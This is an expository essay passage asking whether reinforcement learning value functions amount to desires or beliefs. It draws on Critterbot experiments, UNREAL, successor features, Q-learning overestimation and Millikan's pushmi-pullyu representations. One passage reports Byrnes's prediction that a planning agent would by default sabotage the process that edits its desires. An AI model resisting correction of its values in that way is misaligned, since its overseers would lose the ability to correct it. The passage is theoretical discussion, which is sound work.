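None of these 2,160 predictions affected how the robot moved. It followed a handwritten rule to drive forward, stay near the wall and back away from obstacles, with a random action 5% of the time. Built-in overheating protection stopped the motors to cool about every 14 minutes. Motor temperature was one of the readings the robot was learning to predict, but those predictions played no part in the stops.

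In this work, all of the robot's predictions were about a single policy. A year later, White, Modayil and Sutton (2012) set out to remove this limit in *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning*.

### From motor current to reward

The Critterbot learned to predict the current in its motors, but it would be strange to say that it wanted current. A value function for reward has the same mathematical form as those predictions and can be learned by the same rule, so learning to predict reward can't be enough for wanting it.

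The argument counts against the view that a value function is a desire because of the kind of estimate it is or how the agent learned it. If TD learning made an agent desire whatever it learned to predict, the Critterbot would have had 2,160 desires, some of them contradictory. For example, it would have wanted both a high reading and a long drive past the lamp, each at four timescales.

Recent work on industrial equipment gives an even clearer example of prediction without desire. *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction* (2026) uses GVFs to predict how long a machine will run before it fails and how likely it is to fail in each of several ways. The definition requires only a process that moves from state to state, with no actions or rewards. A worn bearing makes no choices that a forecast of its failure could influence. If the single signal being predicted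 is a reward, the same definition gives the usual discounted value function.

But predictions learned in the same way can be used differently. The corridor table held the same numbers whether an engineer displayed them on a screen or the agent used them to pick its moves. Someone who thinks value functions are desires can agree that the Critterbot didn't want current, but say this is because nothing connected the current forecast to its wheels. In many agents, reward estimates do help determine what the agent does. The argument from motor current therefore shows that a reward forecast need not be a desire, but leaves open whether a particular one is.

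### Demons that maximize their signals

The Horde experiments include learners that fit this reply. Sutton and colleagues distinguish prediction demons, which have a fixed target policy, from control demons, whose target policy is to take the action with the highest value by the demon's own estimate. They compare what prediction demons learn to declarative facts, and say control demons can learn how to achieve goals.

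The learning rules for prediction and control demons differ only slightly. Suppose the next state allows two actions, with estimates of 0.2 and 0.8. A prediction demon whose target policy picks each action half the time uses the average, 0.5, in its TD error, while a control demon uses the higher estimate, 0.8.

In one experiment, eight control demons learned to maximize eight different sensor readings while the robot spun at random for 100,000 steps of about 0.1 seconds. The researchers sometimes paused the learning and let one demon control the robot. The demon for a magnetic sensor turned the robot clockwise and stopped where the reading was highest, while the demon for wheel speed kept it spinning. All eight came close to the best possible behavior. A single demon that controlled the robot as it learned needed about 25,000 steps to perform about as well, so learning eight at once took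 only about four times as long as learning one.

Another control demon learned to maximize the front light sensor's reading, with γ = 0.9. The researchers trained it on a recording of about 8.5 hours of random driving. When they put the robot in the middle of the pen, facing away from a bright light, and let the demon drive, the robot typically turned at once and went straight to the light.

The Critterbot predicted light without seeking it in the nexting experiment, but sought it in this one. Both experiments used TD learning to form estimates from a light reading, so neither the signal nor the learning method explains the difference. The robot sought light here because the light-seeking demon chose actions based on its estimates and the researchers let it control the robot.

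Both conditions were necessary. While the control demon trained on the recording, it had no effect on where the robot went. Its estimates were still forecasts of how much light the sensor would collect if the robot always took the action they rated highest. When the researchers gave the demon control of the wheels, its estimates began to steer the robot toward the light, and none of its numbers had to change. The action test gives a negative result before the demon had control and a positive result afterward.

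### Predictions that trigger fixed responses

A prediction can affect behavior without being used to choose the highest-rated action. Günther, Ady and colleagues (2019), in a report on prediction learning with a robotic arm, describe an experiment that Joseph Modayil and Sutton published in 2014. A robot with limited sensors learned to predict collisions, and the prediction triggered an evasive movement before impact, which reduced the strain on the motors. Without the prediction, the robot could have reacted only after hitting something.

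Modayil and Sutton called this Pavlovian control, after the dogs that learned to salivate at the sound of a bell. As Pilarski, Butcher and colleagues (2022) describe it in *The Frost Hollow Experiments*, a designer fixes a response and a threshold, and the agent makes the response whenever the prediction is above the threshold. Learning changes when the response occurs but not what it is, and no reward is involved.

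For example, let the signal be 1 when the robot hits a wall and 0 otherwise, with a discount factor of 0.5. If the robot is driving at the wall, the prediction is 0.25 three steps before the collision, 0.5 two steps before and 1 one step before. With a threshold of 0.4, the robot turns away two steps before it would hit the wall, and with a threshold of 0.2 it turns three steps before.

If the target policy were the robot's actual behavior, each successful escape would lower the collision prediction, because no collision followed. Eventually the prediction would fall below the threshold, and the robot would drive closer to the wall. A GVF can avoid this by predicting what would happen if the robot kept going forward, because that prediction stays accurate however often the robot turns away.

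This prediction passes the action test, since raising it above the threshold makes the robot turn. But the robot doesn't want the predicted signal, and moves away from it. Turning away doesn't show that the robot wants to avoid collisions either, because the prediction only determines when the robot responds, while the designer chose the response. If the designer had connected the same prediction to the command "speed up", the robot would hit walls harder.

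The fixed response can work against the agent's other goals. If the robot's charging station stood against a wall, the reflex would turn the robot away just before it could dock. Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006) point out in *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will* that animals' Pavlovian responses can also act against their interests, in both natural settings and the laboratory. They also note that these responses are an observer's only evidence that the animal has learned the prediction.

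Predictions can also affect choices more gently. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) describes an agent in which Pavlovian value adjusts the choices of a separate system that learns which actions lead to reward. The idea comes from animal experiments in which a cue for food, for example, makes an animal work harder at an action it has already learned, even though the cue carries no information about that action's outcome.

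In the Frost Hollow experiments, Pilarski and colleagues put prediction and choice in different agents. One agent, a reinforcement learner or in one version a person in virtual reality, tries to collect rare rewards in a simulated world while avoiding hazards that come at certain times. The other, a prediction learner, forecasts the next event and sends the first agent a one-bit signal, 1 for "soon" and 0 for "not soon". The signal changes what the first agent does only because that agent has a reason to avoid the hazard. The researchers consider the arrangement equally relevant to two parts of a single system.

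### An agent that learns to control pixels and doesn't

Most GVFs in modern agents serve as auxiliary tasks, which are extra problems an agent learns in order to develop better internal features for its main task. These GVFs neither choose actions nor trigger them. A well-known early example is DeepMind's UNREAL agent, described in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016). UNREAL adds several outputs, or heads, to the network of an actor-critic agent that sees the screen of a video game.

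One head learned pixel control. The researchers divided the middle of the image into a grid of 20 by 20 cells and treated the change in each cell's pixels from one frame to the next as a reward. For each cell and possible action, the head estimated the most change the agent could cause in the long run after taking that action. The head is like a set of 400 control demons, one per cell, except that the actor chooses all of the agent's moves and trains on the game's own rewards. Jaderberg and colleagues state that their agents make no direct use of the policies that maximize these extra signals.

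The pixel-control head still affected the actor, because the two shared most of their network. To estimate how actions change the view, the shared layers had to develop features for walls, objects and movement, which the actor could also use. On 13 levels of Labyrinth, a set of first-person 3D games, UNREAL averaged 87% of expert human performance, against 54% for the same agent without the additional tasks. It needed about a tenth of the experience to match the simpler agent's best result. On 57 Atari games, it averaged 880% of human performance, but a few very high scores pulled up that average, and the median was 250%. These were record results in 2016, and later agents have surpassed them.

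Learning to control the pixels helped more than predicting how they would change, which helped more than learning to reproduce the image. On the mazes where the researchers compared the three, reproducing the image led to lower final scores than having no extra task. So the task that looks most like a desire produced the most useful features, even though the agent never pursued that task's goal. An engineer could have used the pixel-control head to choose actions, and the agent would then have spent its time changing the pixels on the screen.

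UNREAL also contained a direct counterexample to the idea that predicting reward means wanting it. Another head took three recent frames as input and predicted whether the next reward would be positive, negative or zero. Rewards are rare in these games, so Jaderberg and colleagues trained this head on a sample in which half the examples had a reward. A head trained this way should predict rewards far more often than they occur. That bias could do harm in a value function that trained the actor, but the researchers could allow it because they used the reward predictor only to shape the shared features. This case needs no analogy, unlike the argument from motor current, because the head predicts the agent's actual reward.

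Auxiliary tasks remain in common use. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines them as additional predictions during training that take the agent's internal representation as input and improve it indirectly. They are most useful when reward is rare, because they give the network something to learn from in the meantime. In *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the training objective is the usual one plus a weighted term for the auxiliary task:

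L = L_RL + βL_aux

The additional heads are used only during training, so deleting them afterward does not change how the agent acts. The weight β controls how strongly the auxiliary task shapes the shared features, and setting it to 0 before training may produce a worse agent.

Agents can also find their own auxiliary tasks. *Self-Supervised Auxiliary Task Discovery for Stable Reinforcement Learning in Stock Trading* (2026) applies GVFs to a stock-trading agent and describes methods that adjust which signals the GVFs predict, so that learning to predict them helps with the agent's main objective. The agent in effect selects signals to predict because doing so improves its features, not because it is trying to bring those signals about.

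### Food, salt and successor features

A value function for reward compresses everything the agent expects into one number. An agent can instead keep several forecasts and combine them when it has to choose. Suppose its reward depends on two features of what it finds, food and salt:

R = w₁ × food + w₂ × salt

The weights w₁ and w₂ say how much reward a unit of each brings. The agent can learn one GVF for the total discounted food that follows an action and another for the total discounted salt. Researchers call these forecasts successor features, and usually write them as ψ (psi). The value of an action is then the forecasts times the weights:

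Q(s, a) = w₁ψ_food(s, a) + w₂ψ_salt(s, a)

The idea grew out of the successor representation, which the neuroscientist Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. Jaderberg and colleagues write that this method separates the outcomes of a fixed policy from how reward depends on those outcomes, and that researchers have used this separation to transfer what an agent learned under one reward to another.

For example, suppose an agent at a fork has learned that going left leads to 0.9 units of food and no salt, while going right leads to 0.8 units of salt and no food. It doesn't need salt and finds it mildly unpleasant, so the weights are 1 for food and −0.5 for salt. Later it runs short of salt, and the weight for salt rises to 2.

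| Choice | Forecast (food, salt) | Value with weights (1, −0.5) | Value with weights (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | (0.9, 0) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Right | (0, 0.8) | −0.4 | 1.6 |

The agent goes left with the old weights but goes right as soon as it has the new ones, though it has never received a positive reward there. It switches when the weight for salt exceeds 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125.

An agent that caches a single value for each direction has only 0.9 for left and −0.4 for right, both learned when salt was unpleasant. The change in its need doesn't alter these values, so it keeps going left. If someone pushed it right twice and it received a return of 1.6 each time, a learning rate of 0.5 would raise its estimate for right from −0.4 to 0.6 and then to 1.1, so it would then prefer right. But an agent that always takes the highest-rated action would never make the first visit on its own.

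Successor features pass the correction test for some facts and fail it for others. *Predictive representations* (2024) explains that they let an agent adapt quickly to changes that leave its stored predictions valid, but not to changes that make them outdated. Suppose the agent sees someone move the salt from the right side to the left. Its forecasts are still (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.8), so it goes right and finds nothing. An agent that planned with a model of the fork could use what it saw and go left.

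This makes some animal experiments harder to interpret. In a typical one, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter feeds it until it is full, then tests whether it still presses the lever when no food follows. A rat that stops may be thinking ahead, or it may be combining stored forecasts of food with a lower weight on food. *Predictive representations* points out that the early experiments could not distinguish the two because they changed only how much the outcome was worth. To do so, an experimenter has to change which events lead to which outcomes.

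The forecasts in the food and salt calculation also assume that after the first step the agent goes on behaving as it did before. If the path to the right forks again and one branch leads to much more salt, an agent that used to avoid salt will have learned to take the other branch. Its forecast of 0.8 is correct if it keeps its old habits, but it could now get more salt than that by changing them.

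### What the weights are

Successor features seem to separate belief from desire more neatly than a single value does. The forecasts of food and salt can be wrong, and finding no salt on the right is evidence against the forecast of 0.8 but not against the weight of 2. In Michael Smith's terms, the weight persists when the agent perceives that there is no salt, and together with the forecasts it disposes the agent to go where salt is, as a desire would.

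However, the separation depends on where the weights come from. If a program fits them to the rewards the agent has received, a weight of 2 is an estimate that each unit of salt brings a reward of 2, and it can be wrong like any other forecast of reward. The weight also won't rise just because the agent has run short of salt. The agent would first have to taste salt in its new condition and receive the higher reward, and under the old weights it has no reason to taste it. For the calculation to switch immediately, something other than past reward has to set the weights, such as a gauge of how much salt is in the body.

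Living creatures don't always make the switch immediately. *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes children who skip a meal and become grumpy instead of hungry. They discover how much they want food only when they take a bite. Salt-deprived rats are the best-known example of an immediate switch.

Steven Byrnes has proposed that brains contain something similar to successor features. In his account, many learned predictors, which he calls "Thought Assessors", run in parallel. One might predict whether the animal is about to eat, another whether it is about to taste salt, and another whether it is about to be hurt. Each learns from its own signal about what happened, and none determines what the animal does. A separate function, largely built in by evolution, combines their outputs with the body's current state, so a prediction of food counts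 for much more when the animal is hungry than when it has just eaten. Byrnes associates wanting with this combined result, not with the individual predictions.

The two proposals have the same basic structure, but Byrnes's is less restricted. Successor features rely on a weighted sum, so enough of one feature can always make up for another. With a weight of 1 for food and −5 for poison, a meal with a poison forecast of 0.2 is acceptable if its food forecast is above 1. Byrnes's separate function could instead reject every plan with a poison forecast above 0.1, regardless of the food forecast. It could also ignore salt entirely until the body's salt level falls below some point. In either case, the animal's choices could change while the forecasts stayed the same.

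## The view that the value function is what the agent wants

Engineers can delete a critic after training because a separate actor makes the choices. Other agents have no separate actor and choose each move by comparing value estimates or by running a search that relies on them. Changing the estimates changes where these agents go, and an observer who knows which states they rate highly can predict where they will head. On this view, a value estimate that guides choices in this way is a desire, even though it originated as a forecast.

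### Agents that act on their estimates

The simplest example is Q-learning. Apart from some random moves to explore, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Like a control demon, it also uses the highest estimate in its learning rule:

Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α[R + γ max Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A)]

Here "max" is the largest estimate among the actions available in the next state. The CoinRun agent ran past the place its critic rated highest, but a Q-learning agent can't act against its own estimates in this way, because its policy is to choose the action with the highest estimate.

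Planners use their estimates less directly. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman play in the three board games without being given their rules. MuZero converts the board or screen into an internal state. It predicts the reward and next internal state for any action it might take, and a value and a policy for any internal state. Before each move, it simulates 800 sequences of actions in board games, or 50 in Atari games, concentrating on the promising ones. It then picks a move with a probability proportional to how often the search tried it.

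The score of an imagined sequence is the discounted sum of its predicted rewards and the value estimate for the state where it stops. Suppose one sequence has predicted rewards of 0 and 1 and stops at a state with an estimated value of 5. With a discount factor of 0.9, it scores 0 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 5 = 4.95. Another has predicted rewards of 1 and 1 but stops at a state with an estimated value of 3, so it scores 4.33. The search favors the first because of its higher final value estimate, even though its predicted reward over the two steps is lower. The actual reward plays no part in the search, since the game gives it only after the move.

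MuZero depends less on its value estimates than a Q-learning agent does. When Schrittwieser and colleagues limited it to one imagined sequence per move, it chose moves using only its policy network and still played Atari games well. They suggest that the policy network had absorbed the benefits of search during training. Search improved MuZero's play much more in Go, so deleting the value estimates after training would probably harm its play more there.

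### Byrnes's agent and the process that edits its desires

Steven Byrnes defends a detailed version of this view in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. He discusses agents that plan with a learned model and can find out what is rewarding only by experiencing it. He thinks the human brain works this way.

He begins with DEDRA, an agent that acts on its desires but at first has none. By "desires" he means everything in the agent's cognition that leads it to do one thing rather than another when it is considering both and could do either. They range from wanting to get out of debt to being unable to resist another cigarette.

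Byrnes then adds a simple process, which he calls a demon, that can edit DEDRA's desires. The process has access to the reward and to how far DEDRA's desires are being fulfilled, and it edits the desires to make the two match. In his example, DEDRA gives a scenario 10 points of desire, but it brings a reward of −5. The discrepancy is −15, so with a learning rate of 0.5 the process would lower the desire to 2.5. If the same thing happened again, the desire would fall to −1.25.

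The editing process uses a rule of thumb, such as adjusting the desirability of whatever DEDRA is thinking about at the time, without understanding the world or what the desires mean. When a desire already matches the reward, the editing stops, so the first concept that predicts a reward well tends to keep the credit. For example, if "eating candy" already has the right score and DEDRA later notices that the candy always comes in a red wrapper, it doesn't start to desire red wrappers.

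The story translates into reinforcement learning as follows:

| In Byrnes's story | In the program |
|---|---|
| How much DEDRA desires something | The value function, together with a learned prediction of the reward at each step |
| The gap between desire and reward | The TD error |
| The process that edits desires | The learning rule |

Byrnes concludes that DEDRA and the editing process together maximize reward, while DEDRA alone pursues whatever it currently desires, which may or may not include reward. DEDRA can do some editing by imagining a plan and, if its value estimates and predicted rewards are inconsistent, changing one to match the other. But only the process that receives the reward can systematically attach DEDRA's desires to particular things in the world.

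The resulting desires are often inconsistent, because a rule of thumb changes them piecemeal. A person may want to get an early start and also want to stay in bed, and this conflict isn't an error. In a table of forecasts, however, an inconsistency violates the Bellman equation and means that at least one entry is wrong.

The belief and desire readings also differ in how a capable agent should treat edits to its value function. A forecaster has every reason to welcome corrections, but an agent may not want its desires changed. Byrnes says he wouldn't mind if his brain gradually made him prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but he would mind very much if it made him stop loving his children. He expects that an agent like DEDRA, once it understood its situation, would by default sabotage the editing process, because new desires would interfere with its present ones. This prediction applies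 to future systems, since a Q-learning agent has no representation of the process that edits its table.

One weakness of the account is its definition of desire. If a desire is whatever decides between the options under consideration, a value function that scores plans is a desire almost by definition. Byrnes claims that the brain always chooses the more desirable plan, and accepts that this is nearly a tautology. If someone says they exercised without wanting to, he replies that they must have thought about exercise in a way that made it desirable on balance. Under his definition, the value function's estimate counts as a desire, but it could also be a belief about reward.

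### Means and ends

People usually distinguish what they want for its own sake from what they want as a means to something else, but the corridor table doesn't record this distinction. Although its entry for A is 0.9 only because A leads to the pizza, an agent choosing where to go would treat the 0.9 the same way if A itself supplied the reward.

Byrnes once made a similar claim about brains, that if a thought gets a high score, the computation looks the same whether the thought is valuable as a means or as an end. He removed the passage in January 2026, saying it was wrong, confused or redundant. The claim is true of a value table, but not of every agent that uses value estimates to choose actions. MuZero predicts reward and value separately, so if it made coffee, it could assign grinding the beans a high value and a reward of 0.

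Seth Herd, who has worked on computational models of the brain's dopamine system, proposes in *Human preferences as RL critic values* that human preferences may be largely the output of something like a critic. A person's "values" would then be values in almost exactly the technical sense, estimates of discounted future reward, but based on richer and more abstract concepts than current reinforcement learning systems have. On the strongest version of this view, when someone says they value freedom, their concept of freedom has a high estimate attached to it. Useful subgoals, such as writing one function of a larger program, also have high estimates. Herd suggests that subgoals and values may form a continuum, differing in how high the critic's estimates are and in which contexts.

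Herd's critic trains habits, but unlike the critics that engineers discard, it also estimates how good an outcome would be when a person imagines that outcome before acting. The action test could therefore give an immediate positive result. Herd accepts that people sometimes act from habit, and the critic may then play no part until after the action, if at all.

Herd also raises a problem for his proposal. If merely thinking about freedom produced a reward signal, people could reward themselves by daydreaming and would get nothing done. The critic would have to distinguish imagining freedom from making a plan to achieve it, which Herd thinks it could learn to do fairly easily. Most of the good evidence he cites comes from animals making short and simple predictions, so extending his proposal to abstract values is conjecture. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, the philosopher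 Sara Aronowitz argues that identifying an agent's values with either its estimates of expected value or its representations of reward gives an incomplete account.

### Why such agents chase errors

An agent that chooses actions by their estimated value will favor those with high estimates, even when the estimates are wrong, so it is more likely to choose an action it overrates than one it underrates.

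Suppose an agent enters a room with two actions, left and right. Each pays +1 or −1 on the toss of a coin, so both are worth 0 on average. The agent has tried each once and uses the result as its estimate. There are four equally likely cases:

| Estimate for left | Estimate for right | Estimate for the chosen action |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 |

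Each action's estimate averages 0, but the chosen action's estimate averages 0.5. With ten such actions instead of two, it would average 0.998. More experience reduces the error slowly. After two tries of each of the two actions, the chosen action's estimate still averages 0.375.

The Q-learning rule passes this error back to earlier states. Suppose one door leads to this room, and another gives a sure reward of 0.3 and ends the episode. In three of the four cases, the best action in the room appears to be worth 1, so the estimate for the first door rises toward 0.9. The agent then chooses the first door over the sure reward, even though the room is worth nothing.

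van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, proved that the errors don't have to be random. If several actions are equally good, and the agent's errors about them add up to zero but are not all zero, its highest estimate must be too high. This follows because errors that cancel out must include a positive one, and the maximum picks the largest.

An equal error in every estimate would do no harm because it wouldn't favor one action over another. The same is true of an error in a critic's baseline. Overestimation does harm when it is greater for some actions than for others.

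### Overestimation in Atari games

DQN is a DeepMind agent that combines Q-learning with a neural network. It takes the last four frames of an Atari game as input and outputs a value estimate for each action. To measure overestimation, van Hasselt and colleagues ran the trained agent and compared its estimates with the discounted rewards it went on to collect. The estimates were too high in all 49 games they tested, by widely varying amounts.

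In two of the games, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the agent's estimates of future reward became extremely high during training, and the reward it actually collected fell as those estimates rose.

The remedy is to choose the action with one set of estimates and evaluate it with another. In the room with two coin-toss actions, the agent could toss each coin a second time and rate its favorite by the second result, which is 0 on average. The researchers' version, Double DQN, uses the current network to choose the action and an older copy to evaluate it. Its median score across the 49 games was 114.7%, compared with 93.5% for DQN, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%. In Asterix the score rose from 70% to 180%. But overestimation wasn't always harmful. DQN played Pong optimally even though its value estimates were slightly too high.

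Double DQN reduced overestimation but did not eliminate it. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found that it still overestimated in 56 of 57 Atari games. The exception was Montezuma's Revenge, in which both of the 2015 agents had scored 0. Double DQN evaluates actions with an older copy of its network, which shares many of the current network's mistakes and so often overrates the same actions. Nagarajan and colleagues instead trained two sets of estimates, each evaluating the other's choices. This reduced overestimation in 42 games and improved play in 47.

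Reducing overestimation did not always bring more reward. When the two sets of estimates shared most of a network, the agent's overall score was 31% above Double DQN's. When the researchers gave each set its own network, overestimation fell so far that the estimates were often too low, and the score was 23% above Double DQN's. When they also trained the two networks on separate experiences, overestimation fell further and the agent played poorly. Making the two sets more independent can also make learning harder.

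### When no new experience can correct the estimate

An agent that explores can discover its mistakes. If it overrates an action, it will try that action and collect evidence against its estimate. An agent that learns from a fixed set of recordings can't test its estimates this way.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, showed how much difference this makes. They used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Its actions are continuous, so an agent can't list them all and compare their estimated values. They therefore trained an actor directly to output the action that the value function rated highest.

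In one experiment, the agent learned from a recording of a million steps by another agent, which moved with a lot of random variation. In another, two agents learned at the same time from the same data and with the same method, but only one of them controlled the robot. The other did worse in every trial. In a third experiment, the agent learned from recordings of a trained expert. It soon began to choose actions that the expert had never taken, its value estimates grew without limit, and it failed to learn the task.

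Fujimoto and colleagues call the cause "extrapolation error." A network estimates a value for every action, including those that never appear in the data, and some of these estimates will be much too high. The learning rule then selects the high ones and uses them to raise the estimates for earlier states. To fix this, they restricted the agent to actions resembling those in the data, for which its estimates had some support.

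*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), a follow-up on Atari games, found the same weakness. In its tests, existing methods did worse than the policy that had collected the data, and a version of the restricted method did best.

In these experiments, the agent's value estimates determined what it did, even when following them brought less reward. If "what the agent wants" means what it reliably pursues, then it wanted actions with high estimates.

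### A false belief plus a desire for reward

A defender of the forecast view can explain the same behavior without calling the estimate a desire. Someone who drives to a closed shop for groceries wants groceries and falsely believes the shop is open. Similarly, the Hopper agent might want reward and falsely believe that an untried action would produce it. The word "overestimation" also implies a mistaken forecast, and researchers measure it by comparing the estimate with the rewards that followed.

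Both descriptions predict the same movements. If the agent assigns a value of 2 to an empty room, it will go there whether it desires the room itself or desires reward and wrongly expects reward there. Finding more agents that act on such errors therefore can't show which description is correct.

New information might help show whether an agent wants reward. If someone who wants groceries learns that a shop they had never considered is full of them, they will want to go there, because their desire for groceries combines with the new belief. Similarly, an agent that wanted reward should want to take an action once it learns that the action is highly rewarding.

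Byrnes argues from his own case that expecting a drug to cause intense feelings is not enough to make a person want it. He has never taken cocaine, but he is confident that it would give him very intense feelings, and he knows something about how it acts on the brain from reading neuroscience papers. Yet imagining taking it leaves him mostly neutral. People become addicted to cocaine by using it rather than by reading about it. In his account, this is because direct experience changes the value estimate strongly, while hearsay barely affects it.

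If this is right, a brain can contain two assessments of the same act. The person believes, from reading, that the drug would be intensely rewarding, but the estimate that makes the thought of taking it appealing or unappealing is close to zero. Since the appeal follows the estimate and not the belief, the estimate can't simply be what the person believes about reward. It fails the correction test even though the correct information is available elsewhere in the same brain.

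Informed people may also avoid such drugs because they know about addiction, illness and prison. In a discussion below Herd's post, Herd suggests that people who decide against heroin are taking into account how strongly they prefer not to live as addicts do. A person with accurate beliefs who wanted reward over a whole lifetime might make the same decision. Knowledge of the risks explains the decision better than it explains the lack of craving. A former smoker may refuse a cigarette because of the risks and still crave it, whereas Byrnes reports that he has no craving to resist. But his report is one person's introspection, and it concerns a brain rather than a program whose estimates an experimenter could read.

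Despite this example, the estimate could still be a kind of belief that only direct experience changes, like Fred's belief about the rain. But the example counts against the proposed combination of a desire for reward with the agent's best information about how to get it.

A Q-learning agent is too simple for the argument to apply. It has nowhere besides its value estimates to store what it has read or been told, so its belief about reward can't differ from those estimates, and "it desires the room" and "it desires reward and thinks the room will supply it" describe the same number in a table.

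### Planners that recompute

The cocaine example works because learning a fact leaves the estimate unchanged, but a planner can recompute its estimates when it learns something. Whether the reply still holds depends on what the planner learns and which estimates it recomputes.

DEDRA is a planner, and some facts change its plans immediately. News that a café has closed would end its plan to have breakfast there, but its score for eating breakfast would stay the same. The correction test therefore gives a positive result for facts about what an action will lead to, and a negative one for facts about how rewarding that outcome would be. The cocaine example involves the second kind of fact, because Byrnes already knew what taking it would involve and learned from reading how it would feel.

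An engineer could build a planner that learns about reward from reading as well as from experience. If it read that blue fruit gives a reward of 5, it would enter the 5 in its reward model, recompute its plans and set off for the blue fruit without ever having tasted any. Byrnes's reply fails for this agent because its estimates behave like beliefs about reward. If anything in it resembles a desire, it is the rule that selects the plan with the highest predicted total reward. The reply depends on Byrnes's assumption that the agent learns about reward only by receiving it. MuZero fits that assumption because its training compares its reward predictions with rewards it has observed.

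Even an agent with correct reward predictions can be misled by its stored values. In the corridor example, if someone takes the pizza and the agent's model accounts for this, the model predicts a reward of 0 at the end. The stored values are still 0.9 for A and 1 for B, and the agent plans one step ahead. It walks from A to B as before. At B, going forward scores 0, because the model predicts no reward and the episode ends there. Staying put scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the agent stays at B indefinitely.

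The agent has to recompute the stored value of B. Looking further ahead doesn't help, because a plan to wait at B for n steps scores 0.9 to the power n, which is always above 0. If the agent repeatedly replaces the value of B with the best score it can find with its model, the value drops to 0.9, then to 0.81, and after ten rounds to about 0.35. The value approaches 0 even though the agent takes no more steps and receives no more reward.

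MuZero is less likely to get stuck in this way, because it computes its values from its current observations. If its training had included corridors with and without pizzas, observing an empty one would lower both the predicted reward and the value. A variant called MuZero Reanalyze also repeats its search on old games with its latest networks and trains on the results. Its estimates can therefore improve without any new reward, though the improvement still comes from rewards it has already received. With 200 million frames of experience per Atari game, this variant reached a median of 731% of human performance, compared with 431% for the best earlier agent with that much experience. If a game began to reward something new, MuZero would have to receive that reward before its estimates could reflect the change.

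## The view that it is both, or that desire lies elsewhere

When a Q-learning agent heads for an empty room because it has learned too high a value for going there, we can describe that value as a desire for the room or as a belief that the room will supply reward. Some philosophers accept both descriptions because they think simple minds have states that function as both belief and desire. Others distinguish belief from desire but look for desire outside the value function.

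### The hen's food call

The philosopher Ruth Millikan's *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995) starts from Anscombe's two grocery lists and proposes that some representations work like both lists at once. She names them after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. Her first example is the call a hen makes to her chicks when she finds food. The call describes a fact, roughly that there is food here now, and also directs the chicks to come and eat.

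Millikan derives both contents from the call's function, meaning the effect that explains why hens still make it. Past calls brought chicks to food, so the call's function is to bring them, which makes it directive. It can do this properly only if there is food where the hen is calling, so it is also descriptive. A call can fail in either respect, if there is no food or if the chicks don't come.

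Millikan assumes that the call leads a chick straight to running, without the chick first forming a belief that there is food over there, combining it with a desire to eat, and concluding that it should go. Separate representations of facts and goals are useful only to an animal that can combine them, so she regards pure beliefs and pure desires as later and more sophisticated developments. She suspects that people still have representations of the older kind. For example, an intention to attend a meeting both directs someone to go and describes a future they can plan around.

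Millikan doesn't discuss value functions, but a cached value fits her account quite well. In the corridor agent's Q table, the entry of 0.9 for going forward at A both describes the return that will follow and directs the agent forward. The agent needs no separate desire for reward to act on the entry. If someone takes the pizza away, the description becomes false and the direction useless, and the same TD update eventually corrects both.

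The fit is imperfect because a chick responds to a single call, while the agent compares entries. The agent goes forward only because the entry for doing so, 0.9, exceeds the 0.81 for staying put. If the entry for staying put were 0.95, the agent would stay, although the 0.9 would still describe the return from going forward. The robot that turned away whenever its collision prediction crossed a threshold is closer to the chick, since a single number triggered its response.

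Successor features resemble the later development that Millikan describes. They keep the descriptive forecasts separate from the directive weights, while a plain Q table has no place to store a new need or a new fact. Some simple signals are more flexible than a Q table. Millikan counts the honeybee's dance, which guides other bees to nectar, as a pushmi-pullyu representation, yet she reports that bees ignore a dance that points to what they know is a large body of water.

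In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Marc Artiga objects that adding this idea to the core of teleosemantics, the family of theories that derive content from function, makes every representation pushmi-pullyu. Calling a cached value pushmi-pullyu would then not distinguish it from an ordinary belief.

Ward (2026) sets a higher standard for calling a state directive. The state must help bring about an outcome in a way that isn't tied to any particular behavior, so that it helps explain how the system reaches the outcome under varying conditions. The Q entry for going forward meets this standard poorly because it is tied to one move. If rubble blocked the corridor and a side passage led around it to B, that entry would not help the agent reach B. An agent with a value of 1 for B and a model of the building would take the side passage, because any move that leads to B scores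 0.9. So a state value used with a model comes closer to being directive than a Q value does.

### Probability and desirability in one number

A value can also be both in the sense that it has two ingredients. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in *The Logic of Decision*, defined the desirability of a proposition as an average over the ways it could come true, weighted by how probable each one is if the proposition is true. With two possibilities, S₁ and S₂, the formula is

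Des(A) = P(S₁|A) × Des(A and S₁) + P(S₂|A) × Des(A and S₂)

Suppose a door leads to a pizza (desirability 1) with probability 0.7 and a cold shower (desirability −0.5) with probability 0.3. The desirability of going through the door is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55. If the agent learns that the chance of pizza is only 0.5, this falls to 0.25, even though the agent likes pizza and cold showers as much as before. Wolfgang Schwarz's *A note on the scaling of desirability* makes the general point that beliefs affect desirabilities, and that we have to look at fully specific possibilities to factor those beliefs out. We can't tell from the total alone which probabilities and desirabilities produced it, since an even chance of the shower and a pizza worth 1.6 also gives 0.55.

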